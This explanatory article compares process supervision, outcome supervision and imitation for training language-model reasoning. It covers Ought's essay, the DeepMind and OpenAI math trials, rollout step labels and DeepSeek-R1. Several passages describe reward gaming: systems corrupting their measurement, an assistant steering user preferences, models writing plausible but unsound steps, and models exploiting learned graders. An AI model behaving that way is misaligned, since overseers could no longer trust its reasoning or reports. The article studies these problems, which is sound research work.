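# Training AI on human reasoning steps or on outcomes, and whether either can match longer human deliberation

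## The question and the three ways of training

A large language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, after learning from a huge body of writing which fragments tend to follow which. Developers then train it further to make it useful, and much of that training now aims at reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can reward steps that a competent person would endorse, or they can ignore the steps and reward only a good result.

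People tend to reason better with more time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers for a quick probability and then let them revise it over the next few minutes. The slow answers were more accurate on average, though by less than the researchers had hoped. Slow judgments also take too long to collect in large numbers. If finding the errors in one video lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, nobody will collect millions of such verdicts. A model that learns from people therefore learns mostly from bounded deliberation, meaning thinking done within a short limit of time or reading. The choice of training method bears on whether such a model could still reach the conclusions that the same people would reach after weeks or years.

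### Outcomes, steps and examples

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final result. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and ignore the steps before it. Outcome supervision can also cover results that a program can't check. For example, a person might read two complete answers and pick the better one without marking individual steps. This still gives the model a single judgment on the whole attempt, so *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats such preferences as an extension of outcome supervision.

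Process supervision is feedback on each step of the reasoning, based on that step's own merit. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step of a model's solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives a formal version in which the learner receives, with each attempt, a label of 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid) for every step. The paper also defines a middle case with a label only every *k* steps. This is very nearly full process supervision at *k* = 1, and only the outcome is left once *k* reaches the length of the attempt. Step labels take a lot of work to produce, because an expert has to evaluate every step of every attempt or a formal verifier has to check each inference.

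The definition includes the words "for the step's own merit" because a label on a step can still be outcome supervision. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, for example, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one of their reward models (models that score answers or steps) with a label on every step, but each label recorded whether the whole solution had ended at the right number. A written trace doesn't make training process-based either. Every model in their study wrote out its reasoning, including the ones rewarded only for their answers.

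Imitation training uses solutions written by people. It adjusts the model so that each fragment of a solution becomes more probable given the problem and the text before it. Unlike the other two methods, it does not involve grading what the model writes.

Some researchers count imitation as "process" training. Uesato and colleagues do, on the reasonable ground that a human-written solution supervises the steps as well as the answer. Lightman and colleagues use the term only for grading. The narrower usage is more helpful here, because copying a person's steps and having a person grade the model's steps can push a model in different directions. If the model finds a neater solution than the recorded one, imitation training pushes it back towards the recorded one, since that is the text it is trained to make probable. A grader who can follow the neater solution will approve it. Grading also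 gives the model feedback on its own mistakes, which a set of good human solutions does not provide. People can usually recognise more good reasoning than they have written down, so grading usually limits the model less than imitation does.

Imitation still has defenders. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed in *Imitation and justification* that a model learning the board game Go should copy each human move together with the player's explanation of it. The moves alone don't show everything a good player knows. For example, a ladder is a long chasing sequence, and a learner who watches games in which nobody plays one out will struggle to see why a distant stone that would break the ladder matters. The player's explanation can include the reason. But Christiano also named the main difficulty, that imitating a person may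 be harder than solving the problem. He observed in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't imitate a person exactly, the result depends on how it approximates them. The obvious fallback is to maximise either a rater's score for each action or some measure of outcomes. He thought this sensible but still wanted to fix direct imitation, because maximisation has problems of its own.

### Three things to measure

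Three measures can say whether any of this training worked, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

The simplest measure is whether the answer is correct, such as whether the final number matches the right one or a predicted event happens. Uesato and colleagues call the rate of wrong answers final-answer error.

The soundness of the steps is harder to assess because somebody has to read them. The same study defines trace error as the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. It leaves out solutions with wrong answers because an easy check already catches those, and the dangerous mistakes are the ones that the check misses. In one example, selected for being especially bad, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It reached the right answer,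 12, but claimed along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". A reader would notice these errors, which an answer check would miss. Outside mathematics, readers may also disagree about what counts as a wrong step, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists as an open question whether step grading will carry over to fields such as medicine, law and biology.

The last measure is agreement with considered judgement, meaning what a person would conclude with far more time, information and discussion than they had. Christiano defines this precisely in *Implementing our considered judgment*. In his setup, a person has a few days to answer a question. They may reason, write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and consult an oracle, *J*, which instantly answers any question they ask. *R*[*J*] denotes the answers the person gives with the oracle's help.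 If *R*[*J*] = *J*, several days of further thought, with every related question already answered, would not change any of *J*'s answers, so *J* expresses the person's considered judgement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided the oracle may randomise.

The theorem does not guarantee that the answers are any good, as Christiano acknowledges. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes that adults are past some threshold, since an adult knows to ask "how should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. There could also be perverse fixed points, such as an answer that leads whoever reads it to return that same answer to every question. Even good considered judgement can fall short of the truth, since nobody can deduce the exact weight of Mars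 by thinking alone.

Nobody can observe *J*, so experimenters have to use stand-ins, such as the same person's answer after four minutes instead of fifteen seconds, and hope that the trend continues.

### A forecast, scored three ways

A forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Then news arrives that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for belief revision (changing a probability when evidence arrives), the forecaster should multiply the odds by three, which gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7 (about 43%). A colleague ignores the news and stays at 20%.

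The event does not happen. Squared error, a common way to score forecasts, counts the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the gap between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who updated on the evidence gets 0.18 and the colleague who ignored it gets 0.04, so the worse reasoner gets a much better score.

The picture changes if 43% really was the chance of the event, given the news, and the same situation comes up many times.

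| Forecast | Error if the event happens | Error if it fails | Expected error when the true chance is 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (updated) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.245 |
| 20% (ignored the news) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.297 |

The last column uses the formula for expected squared error, *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true chance and *q* is the forecast. The first term is the error due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and here it is 0.245. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero for the updater and about 0.052 for the colleague.

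Outcome feedback therefore favours the better reasoner on average, but it is noisy. The event doesn't happen four times in seven, and each time the colleague scores better than the updater. The updater's average advantage of 0.052 is small next to the case-to-case spread of about 0.23, so it would take roughly 75 independent questions of this kind for the updater's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. A manager reviewing one forecast can't average over that noise, but a training run with thousands of resolved questions can, and researchers have trained forecasting models this way.

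Someone grading the process could mark the forecast on the day it was made by checking that the prior odds and the multiplication are right and that 43% follows. But the grader also has to know whether "three times as likely" was a fair reading of the news. If it was not, a grader who checks only the arithmetic will approve a bad forecast every time, whereas grading on enough outcomes would eventually expose the error. A model trained by imitation learns to do whatever the recorded forecasters did, so if they tended to underreact to news, it will too.

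Considered judgement could give yet another answer. After a month of reading, the forecaster might decide that the news was only twice as likely if the event was coming as if it was not, which makes the right figure 33%. Neither the single outcome nor a check of the multiplication would have shown this.

All this averaging requires known outcomes. For a forecast about the 2050s, they will arrive too late to help anyone train a model today.

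### Ought's case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who worked at Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, started from the problem of missing outcomes. Their essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers build systems from steps a person can understand, and they supervise each step directly. At the other, developers optimise systems end to end for a final result, and the parts need not mean anything individually. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

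People already trust many things because they understand the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them. Neither group had a large set of past results to learn from. For an AI that advises on business decisions, the outcome-based design trains on returns and favours whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based design trains the AI to copy decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them.

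Their short-term argument concerns which abilities AI acquires first. Outcome data are plentiful for keeping people watching videos, or for persuading them in a short conversation. For multi-decade forecasting, policy and alignment research itself, they are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, AI will get good at the quick tasks and stay poor at the slow ones. They propose breaking long tasks into short pieces that make sense on their own, which people can then demonstrate or check. This proposal depends heavily on whether long tasks can be broken up this way, and Ought ran its own experiments on the question.

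The long-term argument is about systems gaming the measures they are trained on. Nobody can write down "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them" as a training target, so developers use proxies that measure whether things seem good. A capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. Uesato and colleagues give a milder example, in which an assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction may nudge the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action separately, a later change in preferences doesn't affect the reward for the earlier action, so training gives the assistant no reason to cause that change.

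It is a good argument, but a model trained without an outcome measure can still game the grades on its steps. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes examines a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky. He notes that each visible step is itself the outcome of thinking nobody sees, and that the training rewards steps that look better to people than they are. He agrees with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous than a system that habitually seizes control of its feedback. Still, a model that has learned to write plausible steps is a problem if the aim was sound reasoning.

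Process supervision also needs people who understand the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a developer can optimise a layout for power and area without knowing what a good layout looks like, but anyone grading the steps would need detailed expertise. They suggest supervising outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process elsewhere. That seems right, but it means using process supervision on the problems where graders are least sure of their judgments.

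Stuhlmüller and Byun describe the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced, and nobody knows how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks. Training a whole system against a single metric can almost always improve its score, but the parts lose their intended meaning. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped a process-based system might prevent this with an internal evaluator that rejects any change whose only merit is a better overall score. A commenter on the essay asked why maintainers would install that rule when they are under pressure to improve the score. The reply was that a system tuned only to a metric may misbehave on unfamiliar inputs, which maintainers have ordinary reasons to worry about.

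## Mathematics trials that graded steps against answers, 2022 and 2023

Mathematics is well suited to comparing step grading with answer grading, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps. DeepMind compared the two methods on school problems in 2022, and OpenAI did so on harder problems in 2023. Both trials relied heavily on reward models.

### Two ways to label one solution

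Suppose a model is asked, "Ana walks from 9:00 to 10:30 at 3 km an hour, then cycles for half an hour at 16 km an hour. How far does she travel?" The right answer is 12.5 km. The model writes the following solution.

| Step | Text | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The walk lasts 1.5 hours. | correct | correct |
| 2 | The ride covers 16 × 0.5 = 8 km. | correct | correct |
| 3 | The walk covers 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 km. | correct | incorrect |
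| 4 | The total is 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 km. | correct | incorrect |

In step 3, the model adds a speed to a time when it should multiply them. Because 3 × 1.5 and 3 + 1.5 both equal 4.5, the final answer is still right, and every step gets the outcome label "correct". The process label, in the scheme that Uesato and colleagues used, records whether the reasoning is right so far. It changes to "incorrect" at step 3 and stays there, although the addition in step 4 is fine. If the model had multiplied in step 3 but made a mistake in step 4, all four outcome labels would be "incorrect", including those on the three good steps.

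A reward model learns to predict these labels. After each step, an outcome reward model estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, while a process reward model estimates the chance that the steps so far are all correct. Researchers can then sample many solutions to a problem and use the reward model to choose one.

Choosing among solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the process reward model's probabilities for the individual steps. Four steps at 0.95 each give 0.81, but changing one to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.09, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The product also slightly penalises long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference in their trial, solving 77.6% of problems against 78.2% with the product. For the outcome reward model, they used the score at the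 end of the solution. Uesato and colleagues combined scores with voting. They added up the scores of all the solutions that shared a final answer, took the answer with the largest total, and then picked the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

### DeepMind's trial on school problems

The DeepMind team trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in several ways on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. In the most outcome-based version, the untuned model started with only five worked examples in its prompt (a few-shot start). It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded those with wrong answers, and the researchers trained the model on the rest and repeated the cycle. The imitation version learned from the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

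Without a reward model, each version wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave the most common final answer. Final-answer error was nearly the same, at 23.5% for answer-only training and 22.3% for imitation. Answer-only training also needed much less human-written text, since an answer takes one to four text fragments and a worked solution takes hundreds. But trace error was 19.8% for answer-only training and 11.4% for imitation, so the answer-only model more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

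| Training | How it picks a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot start, then final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Few-shot start, then final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Few-shot start, then outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
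| Imitation | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then final answers | outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Two raters read each of about 200 right-answer solutions per model. In the last column, the low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the high end counts it if either did. Most of the ranges overlap, including those behind the comparison of 19.8% with 11.4%. The raters agreed on whether a whole solution was sound 87% of the time, but most solutions were sound, so raters labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.34. On the training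 labels, kappa for finding the first mistake was 0.915, probably because a solution with a wrong answer tends to contain an obvious error.

In one published example, a model told that a class has 30 boys repeatedly said there were 3, then used 30 in the final sum and got the right total. In another, a rater marked a blank line as a mistake, though the researchers thought the reasoning was fine. So the large gaps in trace error are probably real, but the table can't rank the methods that scored between 3% and 6%.

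Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. The best model trained directly on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. That gap holds only for models with a few-shot start. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% when a reward model picked its solutions. Much of the benefit seems to have come from starting with human reasoning, and later training on answers didn't clearly remove it. Without a reward model, trace error was 11.4% with imitation alone and 12.1% with answer training added, a difference well within the noise.

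### How a reward model trained on answers came to check steps

The 5.5% in the table needs explaining because that model started from few-shot prompting and was trained against an outcome reward model, which had learned only from final answers. But that reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

Early steps account for part of this. If a solution goes wrong at step 4, its outcome labels are "incorrect" from step 1, which nobody could have predicted from reading that step. A reward model that gives the correct early steps high scores will therefore match their process labels rather than the outcome labels it was trained on. But the pattern also held on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if wrong reasoning has led to a right answer.

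The researchers suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. In Ana's journey, for example, step 3 adds a speed to a time, but its outcome label is "correct". Across thousands of other solutions, that mistake usually leads to a wrong answer, so the reward model learns to score it low and will probably do so here too. The trace errors give this explanation some support. They cover only solutions with right answers, so selecting solutions by their answers alone would not be expected to reduce them. Yet letting the outcome reward model choose among the imitation model's solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

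It might also explain why training against the reward model led to fewer wrong answers than training against the answers directly (13.8% error against 16.6%). The program that checks answers accepts every solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and the reward model probably rejects some of them.

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing from this result. In school arithmetic, wrong steps rarely produce right answers, so outcome labels also provide a lot of information about the steps. They expected a weaker link between outcomes and steps in domains where bad behaviour helps the result, as it could for the assistant rewarded for user satisfaction.

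The process reward model was also partly outcome-based. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Dropping unreliable raters left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the researchers started with the trained outcome reward model and adjusted it to make the process reward model.

Two further tests gave mixed evidence about the value of sound steps. When the imitation model could decline the 30% of questions where its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on those it answered. The answer-only model's error fell about threefold, perhaps because a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps are meaningful. But on easy problems from a different dataset, MATH, every method got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no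 visible difference between the kinds of supervision.

### OpenAI's trial on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used the full MATH dataset of competition problems and built their large models on the base version of GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K.

For most of the project, the team chose solutions for labelling that had a wrong final answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so labelling them would give it something to learn. The team retrained it as labels came in and repeated the search. In the smaller experiments described below, each label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Labellers stopped at the first bad step. They saw the correct final answer,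 which could clear up their own misunderstandings, but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

So the human judgements of steps in PRM800K depended partly on the answer key. The team used it to choose which solutions to label, and the labellers used it to see where the reasoning should end up. Graders would have no such help on a question with no known answer.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It did much better than the outcome reward model, which only slightly beat a majority vote, and the gap between the two models grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On one trigonometry problem, only about one attempt in a thousand was right, and the process reward model found a right one. On a problem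 about two people swapping coloured balls, however, it accepted a solution that counted 5 favourable cases instead of 10.

The team also tried 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, which the models could not have seen in training.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
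| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting. The samples are small (the two reward models differ by 8 questions in calculus), but the process reward model scored highest on every exam.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair. They wanted the best reward model of each kind, so they trained the outcome reward model on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large and sampled at random. PRM800K would have been poor training data for the outcome model because only 14% of its solutions end correctly.

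They corrected for this in a smaller experiment, using models pretrained with roughly 200 times less computing power. The large process reward model replaced human labellers, which made labels cheap. The small reward models all trained on the same solutions, and only the labels differed. One series was trained on whether the final answer was correct, another on whether the large model judged every step correct, and the last on the large model's step labels up to the first error. For Ana's journey, the answer check would pass the solution, a large model that caught the error would fail it, and the step labels would also mark step 3 as the first error.

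Step labels worked best at every training set size, and the overall verdict worked better than the answer check. These results separate two advantages of grading steps. The overall verdict avoids rewarding lucky answers, and step labels also show where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues thought that locating the mistake explained most of the success. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains an error, so knowing only that an attempt failed provides little information.

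The controlled experiment has its own weakness. Its teacher was a process reward model, so the small models trained on step labels were copying a teacher of their own kind, which may be easier than learning from people. The whole trial also measured answers, and Lightman and colleagues didn't report trace error, so their results can't show whether the solutions the process reward model chose had sounder reasoning than those the outcome reward model chose.

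They also did not change the model that wrote the solutions. In the paper, the step labels trained the selector. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which could suggest that a model had learned to reason better. OpenAI also argued that approving each step is safer, and that in mathematics it improved performance rather than reducing it. It added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

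### Why the trials disagreed on accuracy

DeepMind found almost no difference in final answers, and OpenAI found a large one. Part of the disagreement arises because they made different comparisons. DeepMind's headline result compared imitation with answer-only training, whereas OpenAI compared two reward models choosing from the same solutions. The nearest DeepMind equivalent, in which two reward models chose among the imitation model's solutions, was still a near tie, with errors of 14.8% and 14.1%.

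Lightman and colleagues attributed the rest of the difference mainly to the amount of step labelling. OpenAI had step labels for about 48 times as many solutions as DeepMind, while DeepMind's outcome reward model could learn from 96 automatically graded solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. In OpenAI's small experiment, a little process supervision gave similar accuracy to a lot of outcome supervision, as DeepMind had found. Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labelled solutions grew.

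This seems right, although neither team tested it by adding step labels on GSM8K. The choice of problems probably matters too. DeepMind's outcome reward model already did much of what a process reward model does, which was easier on school arithmetic because a wrong step there nearly always spoils the answer. Lightman and colleagues noted that right answers with wrong reasoning are a particular problem in MATH. DeepMind's process reward model also started as a copy of its outcome reward model, which would tend to keep the two models similar.

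### Labels without people

Both trials are now out of date as measures of what models can do. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has a tenth as many parameters as DeepMind's model, solved 95.6% of GSM8K problems and 83.6% of MATH problems with one attempt at each. It remained unclear how to get step labels without paying for another dataset like PRM800K.

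The usual way to label steps automatically is with rollouts. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times from there, and counts how many of the completions reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used dataset, got its step labels this way. The common version uses eight rollouts per step and labels the step correct if at least one succeeds. This improves on labeling by the original solution's final answer in one respect, because good early steps in a failed solution can still be labeled correct, since another completion may reach the known answer.

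But a rollout measures whether the model can reach the answer from a given step, not whether the step is right. For example, once Ana's third step states that the walk covers 4.5 km, almost every continuation will arrive at 12.5, so the step gets the label "correct".

With eight rollouts per step, the labels also depend on chance. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that the model reaches the correct answer only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the good step is labeled bad. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the error 20% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so the bad step usually passes. Requiring more successes would catch more bad steps but reject more good ones.

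In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, gave the most detailed account of how this goes wrong. The paper appeared in January 2025, the same month that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, explained why it had rejected process reward models for R1. The Qwen team trained separate reward models on labels from rollouts, from a 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge, and from people, and tested each in two ways. In one test, the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and its choices were scored by final answer, with scores averaged over seven benchmarks. The other test was *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none.

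ProcessBench scores are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores poorly. On the hardest problems, the reward model trained on Math-Shepherd passed 95% of the sound solutions but found only 4% of the errors, for a score of 7.7.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
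|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model as judge (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error-finding from the least data. But human labels come last of the lower three rows on right answers, and the Qwen team's rollouts come first. The differences in that column are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four rows. There is still a reason to expect this reversal. The Qwen team read a sample of solutions with right answers and found that many contained errors, increasingly so on harder problems. A good process reward model will give such solutions lower scores, which may hurt its results on a test that grades only answers.

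ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with the same kind of flaw as the one about Ana. On average across four sets of problems, the reward model trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the one trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several published process reward models had shifted towards grading answers rather than steps. In four of them, the lowest score in a solution fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. Models trained on rollouts chose better solutions when the researchers used only the last step's score, while models trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of all the step scores. This is consistent with rollouts training a model to predict whether the answer will be correct, since the prediction at the last step is based on the most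 information.

### Attempts to clean up the labels

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the remainder did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained this way on a larger set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat the majority vote at picking answers (67.6% against 66.2%). However, the filter makes the small reward model depend partly on a much larger model's judgments of each step, which could be wrong in ways that rollouts don't expose. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to find the error, higher than any of the specialised reward models in the comparison.

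The team also compared its 72-billion-parameter process reward model with an outcome reward model of the same size. The process model picked right answers 69.3% of the time and the outcome model 68.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests how well models judge steps, the process model scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. The training data differed, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the result resembles DeepMind's from 2022, with similar accuracy on answers and a large difference in judging the steps.

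Ding and colleagues tried to improve rollout labels without a stronger judge. They compared the labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found errors in both directions. Labels that flagged a mistake too early came mostly from questions the rollout model could rarely solve. In the stronger model they tested, labels that flagged it too late came mostly from questions the model usually got right, because it kept correcting mistakes instead of exposing them, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better labeller.

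Their method therefore uses questions that the model solves fairly often, and softens the labels on the two steps before the apparent error, where the true error may lie. To correct for the model's general weakness, it divides each of these steps' rollout success rate by the model's overall success rate on the question, capping the result at 1. If 40% of rollouts from a step succeed, and the model solves the question 50% of the time from scratch, the label becomes 0.8.

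The paper reports a rise on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the untrained model's score as a judge. A model trained on ordinary rollout labels from Math-Shepherd scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels, which covered only MATH problems, scored 56.5. The new reward model's small lead over the PRM800K model comes from the two easier sets of problems. On the olympiad set, it scored 45.9 against the PRM800K model's 50.7, and it reported errors in more than half of the solutions that had none.

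Some tasks allow exact labels. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi in a formal planning language and used a planning program to find the best solution from each position. A move scores 0 if the rules forbid it, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if it will have to be undone, 0.75 if it is legal but wasteful, and 1 if it is optimal. This gave them close to a million labelled steps. A forbidden move scores 0 even if the puzzle is later solved, whereas a rollout can accept step 3 of Ana's journey because the outcome is right. Pisano and Navigli report that adding these puzzles to PRM800K or Math-Shepherd improved reward models, especially outside mathematics. The labels are only available for problems that a program can already solve perfectly.

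They also argue that up to 25% of PRM800K's labels may be wrong. They base this on OpenAI's requirement that labellers match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time before they could start. That threshold was a minimum for admission, so it is weak evidence of how often labellers who passed later made mistakes.

All these tests concern reward models as judges. Cheng, Li and colleagues studied what happens when step rewards train the model that writes the solutions, a question OpenAI had left for later. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with step rewards, with rewards for checked answers, or with both. Over five benchmarks, checked answers alone averaged 48.3. Their table gives an average of 49.3 for step rewards alone, but the five scores in that row also average 48.3. Both together averaged 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from a single benchmark, where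 the combination scored 82.5 and each reward alone scored 60.0, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of feedback add to each other. *ConsensusBench* (2026) also combines them. It supplements the final-answer reward with rewards for steps that other models have extracted, and warns that those models may have introduced their own bias.

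## DeepSeek-R1 and reward for final answers alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that learned mainly from whether its final answers were right. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. It had no worked solutions to imitate and no grades on its steps, which makes it a nearly pure case of outcome supervision. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account, published that September. The longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has appendices that also cover the approaches DeepSeek tried and dropped.

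### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text and not tuned further. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. DeepSeek gave it a short instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer. A program compared the answer with a reference answer, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model claimed in its reasoning.

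The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. DeepSeek's version, called group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring the layout reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, with limits on how far the model can move in one update or drift from a recent copy of itself. If only one attempt is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

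Every step in an attempt gets the same score. If the solution about Ana's journey were among the attempts with the right final answer, the step that added a speed to a time would get the same +1.73 as the good steps. Training discourages that mistake only through other questions, where it usually leads to a wrong answer.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored far lower. During training, the model's responses grew much longer, and it started to recheck its work and try alternative methods. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and accuracy jumped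 at the same time.

But R1-Zero had learned a lot from people before this training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including written reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. They think this is why the model could produce plausible attempts for the training to select from. As a check, they ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the same exam, against 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without copying another reasoning model, but not that it could do so without human mathematics, which Qwen2-Math-7B was also trained on.

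The size of the starting model also matters. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. The lack of improvement is roughly what we would expect from the scoring formula when a model almost never gets a hard question right.

### Why DeepSeek stopped grading steps

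DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave them up. Guo and colleagues explain that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to decide whether a step is right. Labels from models were not good enough, and people could not label steps in the quantities needed. They also found that a model in training learns to exploit any grader that is itself a trained model, so developers have to keep retraining the grader, which takes extra resources. They agreed that process reward models are good at choosing among finished responses, which is how OpenAI had used them in 2023, but thought the benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the computing power.

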